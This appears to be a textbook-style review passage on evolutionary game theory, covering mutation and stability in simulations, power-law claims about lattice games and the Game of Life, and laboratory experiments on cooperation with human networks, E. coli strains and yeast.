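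Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) find in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 for a strategy with no advantage. If one newborn in 10,000 is a mutant, and a third of the mutants play tit-for-tat, defection lasts about 23,000 generations on average. At a tenth of that mutation rate, it lasts ten times as long. The length of a stable period in such a model is therefore weak evidence of how well its strategy resists invasion unless the mutation rate is also stated.

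When more strategies are available, no stable period is sure to last. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) base their argument on indirect invasions, which have two steps. First, a mutant that behaves exactly like the residents as long as it meets only them can become common by drift. It then lets in a strategy that the residents alone would have kept out. If nobody makes mistakes, for example, unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then invade. Followers let in Convincers in the same way. In a population of 1,000, a single mutant with no advantage has about a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 players, which is roughly the share that Convincers needed above.

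Long stability in a simulation can thus mean that the modeller left out the strategies that would end it. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an equilibrium in which a forgiving strategy does well. The equilibrium remained stable when mutation was added, which the paper attributes partly to its restricted set of strategies.

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), published in August, Nowak varied the mutation process itself. His players respond to the outcome of the previous round, or of the previous two, with certain probabilities. In a game where cooperating costs 95% of the benefit it gives the partner, the population switched between cooperative and defective periods. He counted a period as cooperative once the average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum, and as over only when it fell below 70%, so that small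 fluctuations did not count as switches. With 1,000 players and strong selection, he found three regimes:

| Share of players who mutate per generation | How the population spends its time |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | in both states, but more in defection |
| 0.5% to 5% | almost entirely in cooperation |
| Above 5% | almost entirely in between |

More mutation shortens the defective periods, which end when mutants resembling tit-for-tat form a small group that can invade the mixed population (the model has no lattice). Cooperative periods end when reciprocators drift into being too lenient. In a population of 100, more mutation shortens the cooperative periods too. With 500 or 1,000 players, it leaves them as long or lengthens them, up to a limit, because a varied community of strategies slows the drift. Someone who simulated only 100 players at a low mutation rate would therefore see cooperation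 collapse repeatedly and might take this for a general law.

The kind of mutant matters as much as the mutation rate. Nowak usually gave each response probability a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1. When he drew the probabilities evenly from the whole range, the populations reached much lower payoffs. Updating players one at a time instead of simultaneously did not change his main findings.

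García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested the assumption that a mutation is equally likely to turn any strategy into any other. They replaced it with other plausible patterns in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a public goods game with punishment, and cooperation decreased in both games. Mutation cannot be treated as a background detail, because plausible versions of it can lead to different levels of cooperation. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for a related choice, which strategies to include. The first is to use an unbiased set of strategies that are equally demanding to compute.

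Nowak also found a stable period that never ended. In some Snowdrift games, two players do best by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. Players who remember one round can do this, and a population that starts out taking turns continues to. From a random start, however, the population settled on strategies that keep the same player cooperating for long periods, and turn-taking could not invade. When players remembered two rounds, the population no longer got stuck this way. A run that looks permanently stable may be stable because of its starting state and a limit on memory.

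### Do the bursts follow a power law?

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that bursts of change come in all sizes, with no typical size. The number of bursts then falls as a power of their size, a pattern called a power law. The usual explanation is self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems move on their own to a point where a tiny disturbance can have effects of any size. The standard example is a sandpile that steepens as grains fall on it one by one, until a single grain can set off anything from a small slide to an avalanche.

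In *Self-organized criticality in spatial evolutionary game theory* (1998), Killingback and Doebeli studied a family of lattice games controlled by one parameter. They reported that, over a range of the parameter's values, the lattice develops structures on all scales of length and time, and the relevant statistics follow power laws.

Lim, Chen and Jayaprakash (2002), in *Scale-Invariant Behavior in a Spatial Game of Prisoners' Dilemma*, reach a different conclusion about the closely related model of Nowak and May. They report that a disturbance in that model either changes little or sets off activity that never settles. They found power laws only after adding randomness. In their version, a player copies its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour's average payoff exceeds its own by more than a random threshold, which can be negative and changes whenever the player is replaced.

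They let the lattice settle, flipped one player's strategy and counted the sites where the disturbed lattice differed from an undisturbed copy at any time before activity stopped. They repeated this up to 20,000 times or more for each lattice size. The distribution of the counts followed a power law for b between 1.5 and 1.6 and between 1.67 and 1.75, where thin networks of defectors separated zones of cooperators. At b = 1.55, in the lower range, the distribution of the number of strategy changes in a burst had an exponent of about 1.4, so a burst ten times as large was about 25 times rarer. In the upper range the exponent was about 1.1.

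Lim and colleagues stress that their evidence is limited. Their lattices were only 20 to 160 sites wide, and they could not rule out that large bursts become exponentially rare. Their scaling also gives a reason to doubt that bursts can be of any size, because the largest burst grows much more slowly with the lattice than it should if they could. To bring the results for different lattices onto one curve, they had the largest affected area grow as the lattice's width to the power 0.4. An eightfold increase in width then makes the largest burst only about 2.3 times as large, although the lattice has 64 times as many sites.

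The distribution of burst sizes can also depend on how a burst is defined. In *Critical behavior in an evolutionary Ultimatum Game* (2007), players divide a sum of money, and one of them can reject the other's offer. Burst sizes followed a power law when one quantity was used to mark where a burst starts and stops, but their distribution fell off exponentially when the players' acceptance thresholds were used instead.

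Power laws do not appear everywhere in these models either. *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata* found them only for a range of payoffs that depended on the neighbourhood. In *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction*, every burst covered the whole system when a parameter k was 2 or less, and clear power laws began only at about 3.5. Those power laws held for every population size the researchers tried, which is better evidence than results from a single lattice size.

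John Conway's Game of Life, a simpler lattice model, shows what can go wrong. Each site is alive or dead. A live site survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead site comes to life if exactly three are. All sites update at once. Bak, Chen and Creutz reported in *Self-organized criticality in the "Game of Life"* (*Nature*, 1989) that the game organises itself into a critical state. The game has no adjustable parameter, so it seemed to reach that state without tuning.

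Blok and Bergersen (1999), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous updating in the "game of Life"*, updated only a random fraction of the sites in each step. As they lowered the fraction, the Game of Life went through a phase transition. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes how the lattice settles into fixed patterns on one side of the transition and forms labyrinths that never stop changing on the other. *Nonsynchronous updating in the multiverse of cellular automata* (2015) reports that updating sites one at a time in random order produced a labyrinth with about 44% of the sites alive and none of the game's familiar shapes.

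The ordinary Game of Life is close to this transition, which researchers found only by varying the order of updating. Blok and Bergersen conclude that this closeness is why the game appears critical. Near a continuous transition, bursts follow a power law up to some large size and then become rare, much as a losing strategy lingers near its extinction threshold. A small lattice may not show the cut-off.

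The claims of Killingback and Doebeli and of Lim and colleagues need the same test. The bursts that Lim and colleagues report consist of simultaneous updates. Saif and Gade found a threshold in Nowak and May's model, but the share of cooperators jumps there instead of changing continuously, so the threshold gives no general reason to expect power laws nearby.

The lengths of the calms offer another check. If each calm ends when a rare cluster or mutant appears, its risk of ending is the same in every generation, and the lengths follow an exponential distribution with a typical length. A power law would mean that the risk falls the longer a calm has lasted. *Punctuated equilibria and 1/f noise in a biological coevolution model* reports a power law with an exponent near −2 for how long its ecological communities survive. Its species interact at random and not on a lattice, so even a genuine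 power law among the calms would not be evidence that space produced them.

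## Experiments with people and microbes

Periods of calm in a population of evolving strategies can last thousands of generations, far longer than volunteers could play. Laboratory experiments can still test two of the other patterns. Researchers have used people to look for lasting zones of cooperation, and bacteria to look for strains that invade one another in a cycle. In the experiments with people, they can also measure how players revise their choices, which modellers have to assume in simulations.

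In these experiments, each volunteer occupies one site of a virtual network and makes one choice per round, which applies to all neighbours. After each round, volunteers see what each neighbour chose and usually what that neighbour earned. They receive their own winnings in cash at the end. In a control treatment, the computer reshuffles everyone's position every round, so no cluster of cooperators can last. If fixed positions help cooperators, cooperation should stay higher without the reshuffling.

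### Three grids without a benefit

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4×4 grid with wrapped edges, so everyone had four neighbours. For each neighbour, a player earned 30 cents from mutual cooperation, 10 from mutual defection, 40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

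In the 15 groups with fixed positions, 70.0% of players cooperated at the start, compared with 70.6% in the 10 reshuffled groups. Cooperation then declined in both, with no significant difference between them. The control was imperfect because, in a group of 16, a reshuffled player still met any given member in about one round in four.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues placed 169 students on a 13×13 lattice, a larger grid where clusters have more room. Each student had eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid nothing. These are Nowak and May's payoffs with a temptation b of about 1.43.

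The imitate-the-best rule favours cooperators at this b. When Grujić and Fosco's team simulated that rule on a 13×13 lattice, the population ended with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, depending on the starting state. The students reached neither outcome. More than half cooperated at first, but cooperation fell for about 25 rounds and then stayed low for the rest of the 47. The same students played 60 reshuffled rounds, in which about 20% cooperated, and then 58 rounds in new fixed positions, where cooperation restarted at 32% and soon fell back to about the level of the reshuffled rounds.

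The largest of these experiments was run in December 2011 in 42 secondary schools in Aragón, Spain. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, put 625 students on a 25×25 lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Simulations had suggested that such uneven networks would especially favour cooperation. The payoffs were again in the ratio 10 to 7, with zero for the other outcomes.

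Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then more slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were almost identical. In the 59 reshuffled rounds that followed, cooperation was low from the beginning.

In both larger experiments the same students played the fixed rounds first, so the control's low start partly reflects what they had already learned. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups, and they still found no benefit. They also had 25 independent groups, whereas each of the larger experiments ran each arrangement only once.

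### How people revise their choices

Traulsen and colleagues found that players sometimes switched strategy even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, which left no other strategy to imitate. In these cases, cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. The figure for cooperators is less certain because it comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors.

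The model fitted to the whole experiment combined imitation of the best-scoring neighbour with random choice. In the best fit, about 76% of choices were random at the start and about 30% by round 25. With that much randomness, simulations with fixed and reshuffled neighbours gave almost the same results, because clusters broke up before they could affect the outcome. In the textbook's runs at b = 1.85, far less randomness nearly eliminated cooperation.

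Some of this switching may be deliberate. Grujić and Fosco's team suggest that players sometimes defect to exploit a cooperative neighbourhood, and sometimes cooperate to encourage others to do the same. In a questionnaire, many of their students described wanting to encourage cooperation.

Imitation is hard to detect because defection is nearly always the best-scoring choice a player can see, so a player who keeps defecting looks like an imitator. To correct for this, Grujić and Fosco's team kept each student's sequence of choices but reassigned the students to random places on the grid. The real data contained no more apparent imitation than the shuffled data. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same test to Traulsen and colleagues' data and found a small but significant excess of imitation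 over chance.

Payoffs do seem to have some influence. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a version of the Fermi rule in which a player considers the best-scoring neighbour who made the opposite choice. They estimated that a player has about a 65% chance of switching if that neighbour earned 50 cents more, and about a 35% chance if the neighbour earned 50 cents less. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0, the noise K is about 4, ten times the level at which cooperators did best in simulations with four neighbours.

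Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no sign that payoffs affected students' choices. The largest payoff difference a student saw in the neighbourhood did not predict the student's next choice.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested whether people imitate successful neighbours by showing the neighbours' earnings to only five of nine groups. Each group of 16 played on a 4×4 grid for 50 rounds, and all players saw their neighbours' choices. In their fitted model, a player who earned 10 points less than a neighbour switched about 44% of the time when the neighbours' earnings were visible and about 35% when they were not. With no difference in earnings, both figures were about 29%. People therefore responded to a neighbour's success, but far less reliably than an imitate-the-best player would. Showing earnings did not raise cooperation, since the successful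 neighbour was usually a defector.

Players respond more clearly to what their neighbours did. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last 58 rounds on the 13×13 grid, their probability of cooperating again was above one half when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected rarely cooperated next, and having cooperating neighbours made them no more likely to do so. Grujić and Fosco's team call this moody conditional cooperation. It differs from tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperating as soon as its opponent does.

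About a quarter of the students in the first part of that experiment, and nearly half in the last, hardly responded to their neighbours. Most of these students almost always defected. A simulation with one average rule for everyone reproduced the overall level of cooperation, but a realistic spread of earnings appeared only when the researchers included the unresponsive players.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people behave differently when their partners keep changing. On the 13×13 grid, conditional cooperation disappeared when players were reshuffled, which makes rewarding or punishing a neighbour pointless. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same pattern of behaviour whether partners were fixed or reshuffled. This may be because their groups were smaller, so partners soon met again, and because the reshuffled players had never played with fixed positions.

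Their paper also simulated imitate-the-best with random choices, the Fermi rule with random choices, and moody conditional cooperation, each fitted to the data. None of these rules produced more cooperation on a lattice than with reshuffled neighbours, even on lattices much larger than the experiment's. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) let the tendencies of moody players change under several updating rules. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat choices that worked well for them, reproduced all the experimental results.

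These findings are strong evidence against imitate-the-best as a description of how people play such games. The Fermi rule describes their behaviour better, but only with a lot of noise and additional random switching. The frozen rectangles and moving chaotic clusters in Nowak and May's model require far more consistent copying than anyone has measured in people.

### When fixed partners helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments had used payoffs at which theory predicts no benefit from a network. They tested a condition from models in which payoffs only slightly affect imitation. Cooperation should succeed if the benefit that a cooperator gives each neighbour, divided by the cost per neighbour, exceeds the number of neighbours k. For payoffs that don't split into a benefit and a cost, the condition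 becomes

$$\frac{T+R-P-S}{T+P-R-S} > k.$$

With Nowak and May's payoffs, this means b must be below (k+1)/(k−1), which is about 1.29 for eight neighbours and 1.67 for four.

The players were arranged in a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour, and defecting cost nothing. In the laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each, and each neighbour of a cooperator received 60 points. Cooperation stayed high and stable in the seven sessions with fixed positions. It declined in the six sessions with reshuffled positions, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower there than in the fixed sessions.

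Rand and colleagues then recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds, covering every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a benefit of 20, 40 or 60 points per neighbour. After an initial adjustment, cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and kept falling in the other six. In separate sessions, they reshuffled players in the three favourable combinations, and cooperation declined.

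Clusters of cooperators formed only when the condition held. Defectors then no longer earned significantly more than cooperators, because cooperators mostly interacted with one another. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators also switched to defection less often, 5.1% of the time compared with 14.1% when the condition did not hold.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation with fixed partners |
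|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | declined from 70% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | fell from above 50% to a low level |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | fell from about 60% to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 2 | 6 | stayed high |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 or 4 | above the number of neighbours | stabilised |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2, 4 or 6 | at or below the number of neighbours | kept falling |
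| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | fell from 50% to between 30% and 40% |

The condition explains the failures in the first two rows, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice met it and cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues reply that this was a single run with secondary-school students, who may have experimented more than older players. Six years later, Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that met the condition and expected between 45% and 60% cooperation. They got much less, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a larger margin.

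Random switching is one reason to expect this. Rand and colleagues calculate that if 5.1% of choices are random, the ratio must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. Grujić and Lenaerts's ratio of 5 is barely above the four-neighbour threshold, which rises as players switch more. Rand and colleagues' success with four neighbours came at a ratio of 6. A higher rate of random switching could therefore explain both failures, although how often cooperators switch seems to depend on how promising the game looks.

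The condition's success doesn't show that people imitate successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues point out that it would also work if people simply kept cooperating as long as they didn't lose by it. When the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, one cooperating neighbour more than repays the total cost of cooperating.

Reciprocity may also contribute, because reshuffling both breaks up clusters and removes the chance to reward or punish a partner. Rand and colleagues counter that fixed partners did not save cooperation when the ratio was too low. However, a player with two neighbours can reward or punish each of them more effectively than one with eight, so their experiments can't fully separate reciprocity from clustering. There is good evidence that fixed positions can help cooperation, but weaker evidence about why.

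### Bacteria in a cycle

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* release colicins, toxins that kill other strains. In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale used three strains to set up a rock-paper-scissors competition. The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, whose resistance makes it worse at taking up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because making toxin slows the producer's growth. Over 24 hours in flasks, the resistant strain completed 1.9 times as many doublings as the producer and 0.59 times as many as the sensitive strain.

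The biologists grew all three strains together in three environments and moved a sample to fresh medium every day:

- In the shaken flask, every cell could meet every other.
- On the static plate, the strains grew in patches on a solid surface. To transfer them, the biologists pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern.
- The mixed plate was the same, except that they pressed the old plate down four times at random angles, which scrambled the pattern.

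On the static plate, all three strains remained common for the week, about 66 bacterial generations. In the flask and on the mixed plate, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below the detection limit, and only the resistant strain remained common. The mixed plate is the more informative control because it differs from the static plate only in the daily scrambling. Each treatment had three replicates, and other starting proportions and arrangements gave similar results.

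Local contact thus preserved the cycle, as it does in the simulations of Reichenbach and colleagues. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains why the toxin producer needs local contact. Although the producer uses its own resources to make the toxin, in a well-mixed culture it shares the benefit of killing with every other resistant cell. On a surface, it gets most of the space it clears.

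Photographs of the static plates show the resistant strain advancing into the producer and the producer advancing into the sensitive strain. They do not show the sensitive strain advancing into the resistant one, because the two grew equally densely. The biologists inferred this advance from the lack of a steady decline in the sensitive strain. They describe patches that chase one another, which is evidence for cyclic invasion but not for rotating spirals.

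Later experiments varied the loop. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered strains that each produce a different toxin and resist the toxin of the strain they attack. Its title fits the simulated loops in which the least successful attacker ends up outnumbering its predator. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that the environment can also change the game.

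Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, studied toxin-producing, sensitive and resistant strains as they spread into empty territory. They adjusted growth rates genetically to arrange the strains in either a cycle or a simple hierarchy, and examined what allows all three to coexist as the colony grows.

### Cooperative yeast and expanding fronts

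Baker's yeast lets researchers study cooperation that doesn't involve decisions. Yeast cells can't absorb sucrose, so some release an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* describes how researchers deleted the gene for the enzyme to create a cheater strain, which eats the simpler sugars without making the enzyme. The cooperators, which do make it, survived even in well-mixed cultures because they have preferential access to some of the sugar they produce.

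This makes the yeast game closer to Snowdrift than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator among cheaters still gets some sugar and can do better than the cheaters around it. An experiment that finds cooperating yeast on a surface therefore has to show that they do better there than in a mixed culture.

In 2013 Datta and colleagues reported that cooperating yeast became more common at the front of a population spreading into new territory, and that cooperators could outrun a following wave of defectors. This front differs from tit-for-tat's advance into defectors because the yeast were moving into empty space rather than displacing rivals.

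*High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* objects that such a gain may last only while there is empty space left to fill. In its simulations, however, selfish individuals create new empty space, so cooperators can keep expanding within a limited area, much as in Epstein's model at R = 1.

Microbes also lack the fixed neighbourhoods of a lattice. According to *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations*, sugar gradients in growing colonies extend over a few hundred micrometres. This distance shrinks as cells absorb sugar faster, so the number of neighbours that benefit from a cooperator changes as the colony grows.

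Cooperators sometimes cluster with a different kind of cooperator. *McComedy*, which presents a program for simulating microbes, describes an experiment by Momeni and colleagues with three yeast strains. One released lysine and needed adenine, another released adenine and needed lysine, and the third consumed lysine but gave nothing in return. The two cooperating strains grew intermixed, while the cheater became spatially separated from them. Cooperators were still next to other cooperators, as in a zone on a lattice, but each needed the other strain.

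### Short runs and small groups

None of the experiments with people lasted more than 60 rounds in fixed positions. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on Traulsen and colleagues' work, argues that their 25 rounds were too few and recommends at least 60, because average payoffs in its simulations fell at first and recovered only after about 40 rounds. The experiment on the 13×13 grid showed no recovery in 58 rounds. But the simulated players also played against themselves, which people in these experiments don't do, so the simulations may not apply to them.

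Researchers also disagree about whether cooperation had stopped falling. Grujić and Fosco's team compared the first and last 20 rounds of the final part of their experiment and found no change in how students responded to their neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw cooperation decline slowly until the end, which they attribute to a small but steady number of conditional cooperators becoming defectors.

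Longer games would not necessarily reveal the long transients found in simulations, which usually arise when players only copy. When people switch spontaneously in a tenth or a quarter of cases, both choices persist and the effects of the starting arrangement disappear much sooner. The groups were also small, averaging 8.4 players in Rand and colleagues' laboratory sessions, so a cluster of four cooperators filled about half the ring.

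Every experiment described here had all players choose in the same round, so the effect of updating order remains untested with people. Nowak and May's cooperators did best when all players updated together, but most groups of people did not sustain cooperation under that arrangement.

The bacterial experiment came closest to testing how strategies evolve. The biologists stopped it after a week because some sensitive bacteria had mutated into new resistant ones, which formed dense spots inside the producers' patches. Mutants like these end the stable periods in Lindgren's model, and a longer run could have shown whether they upset the cycle.
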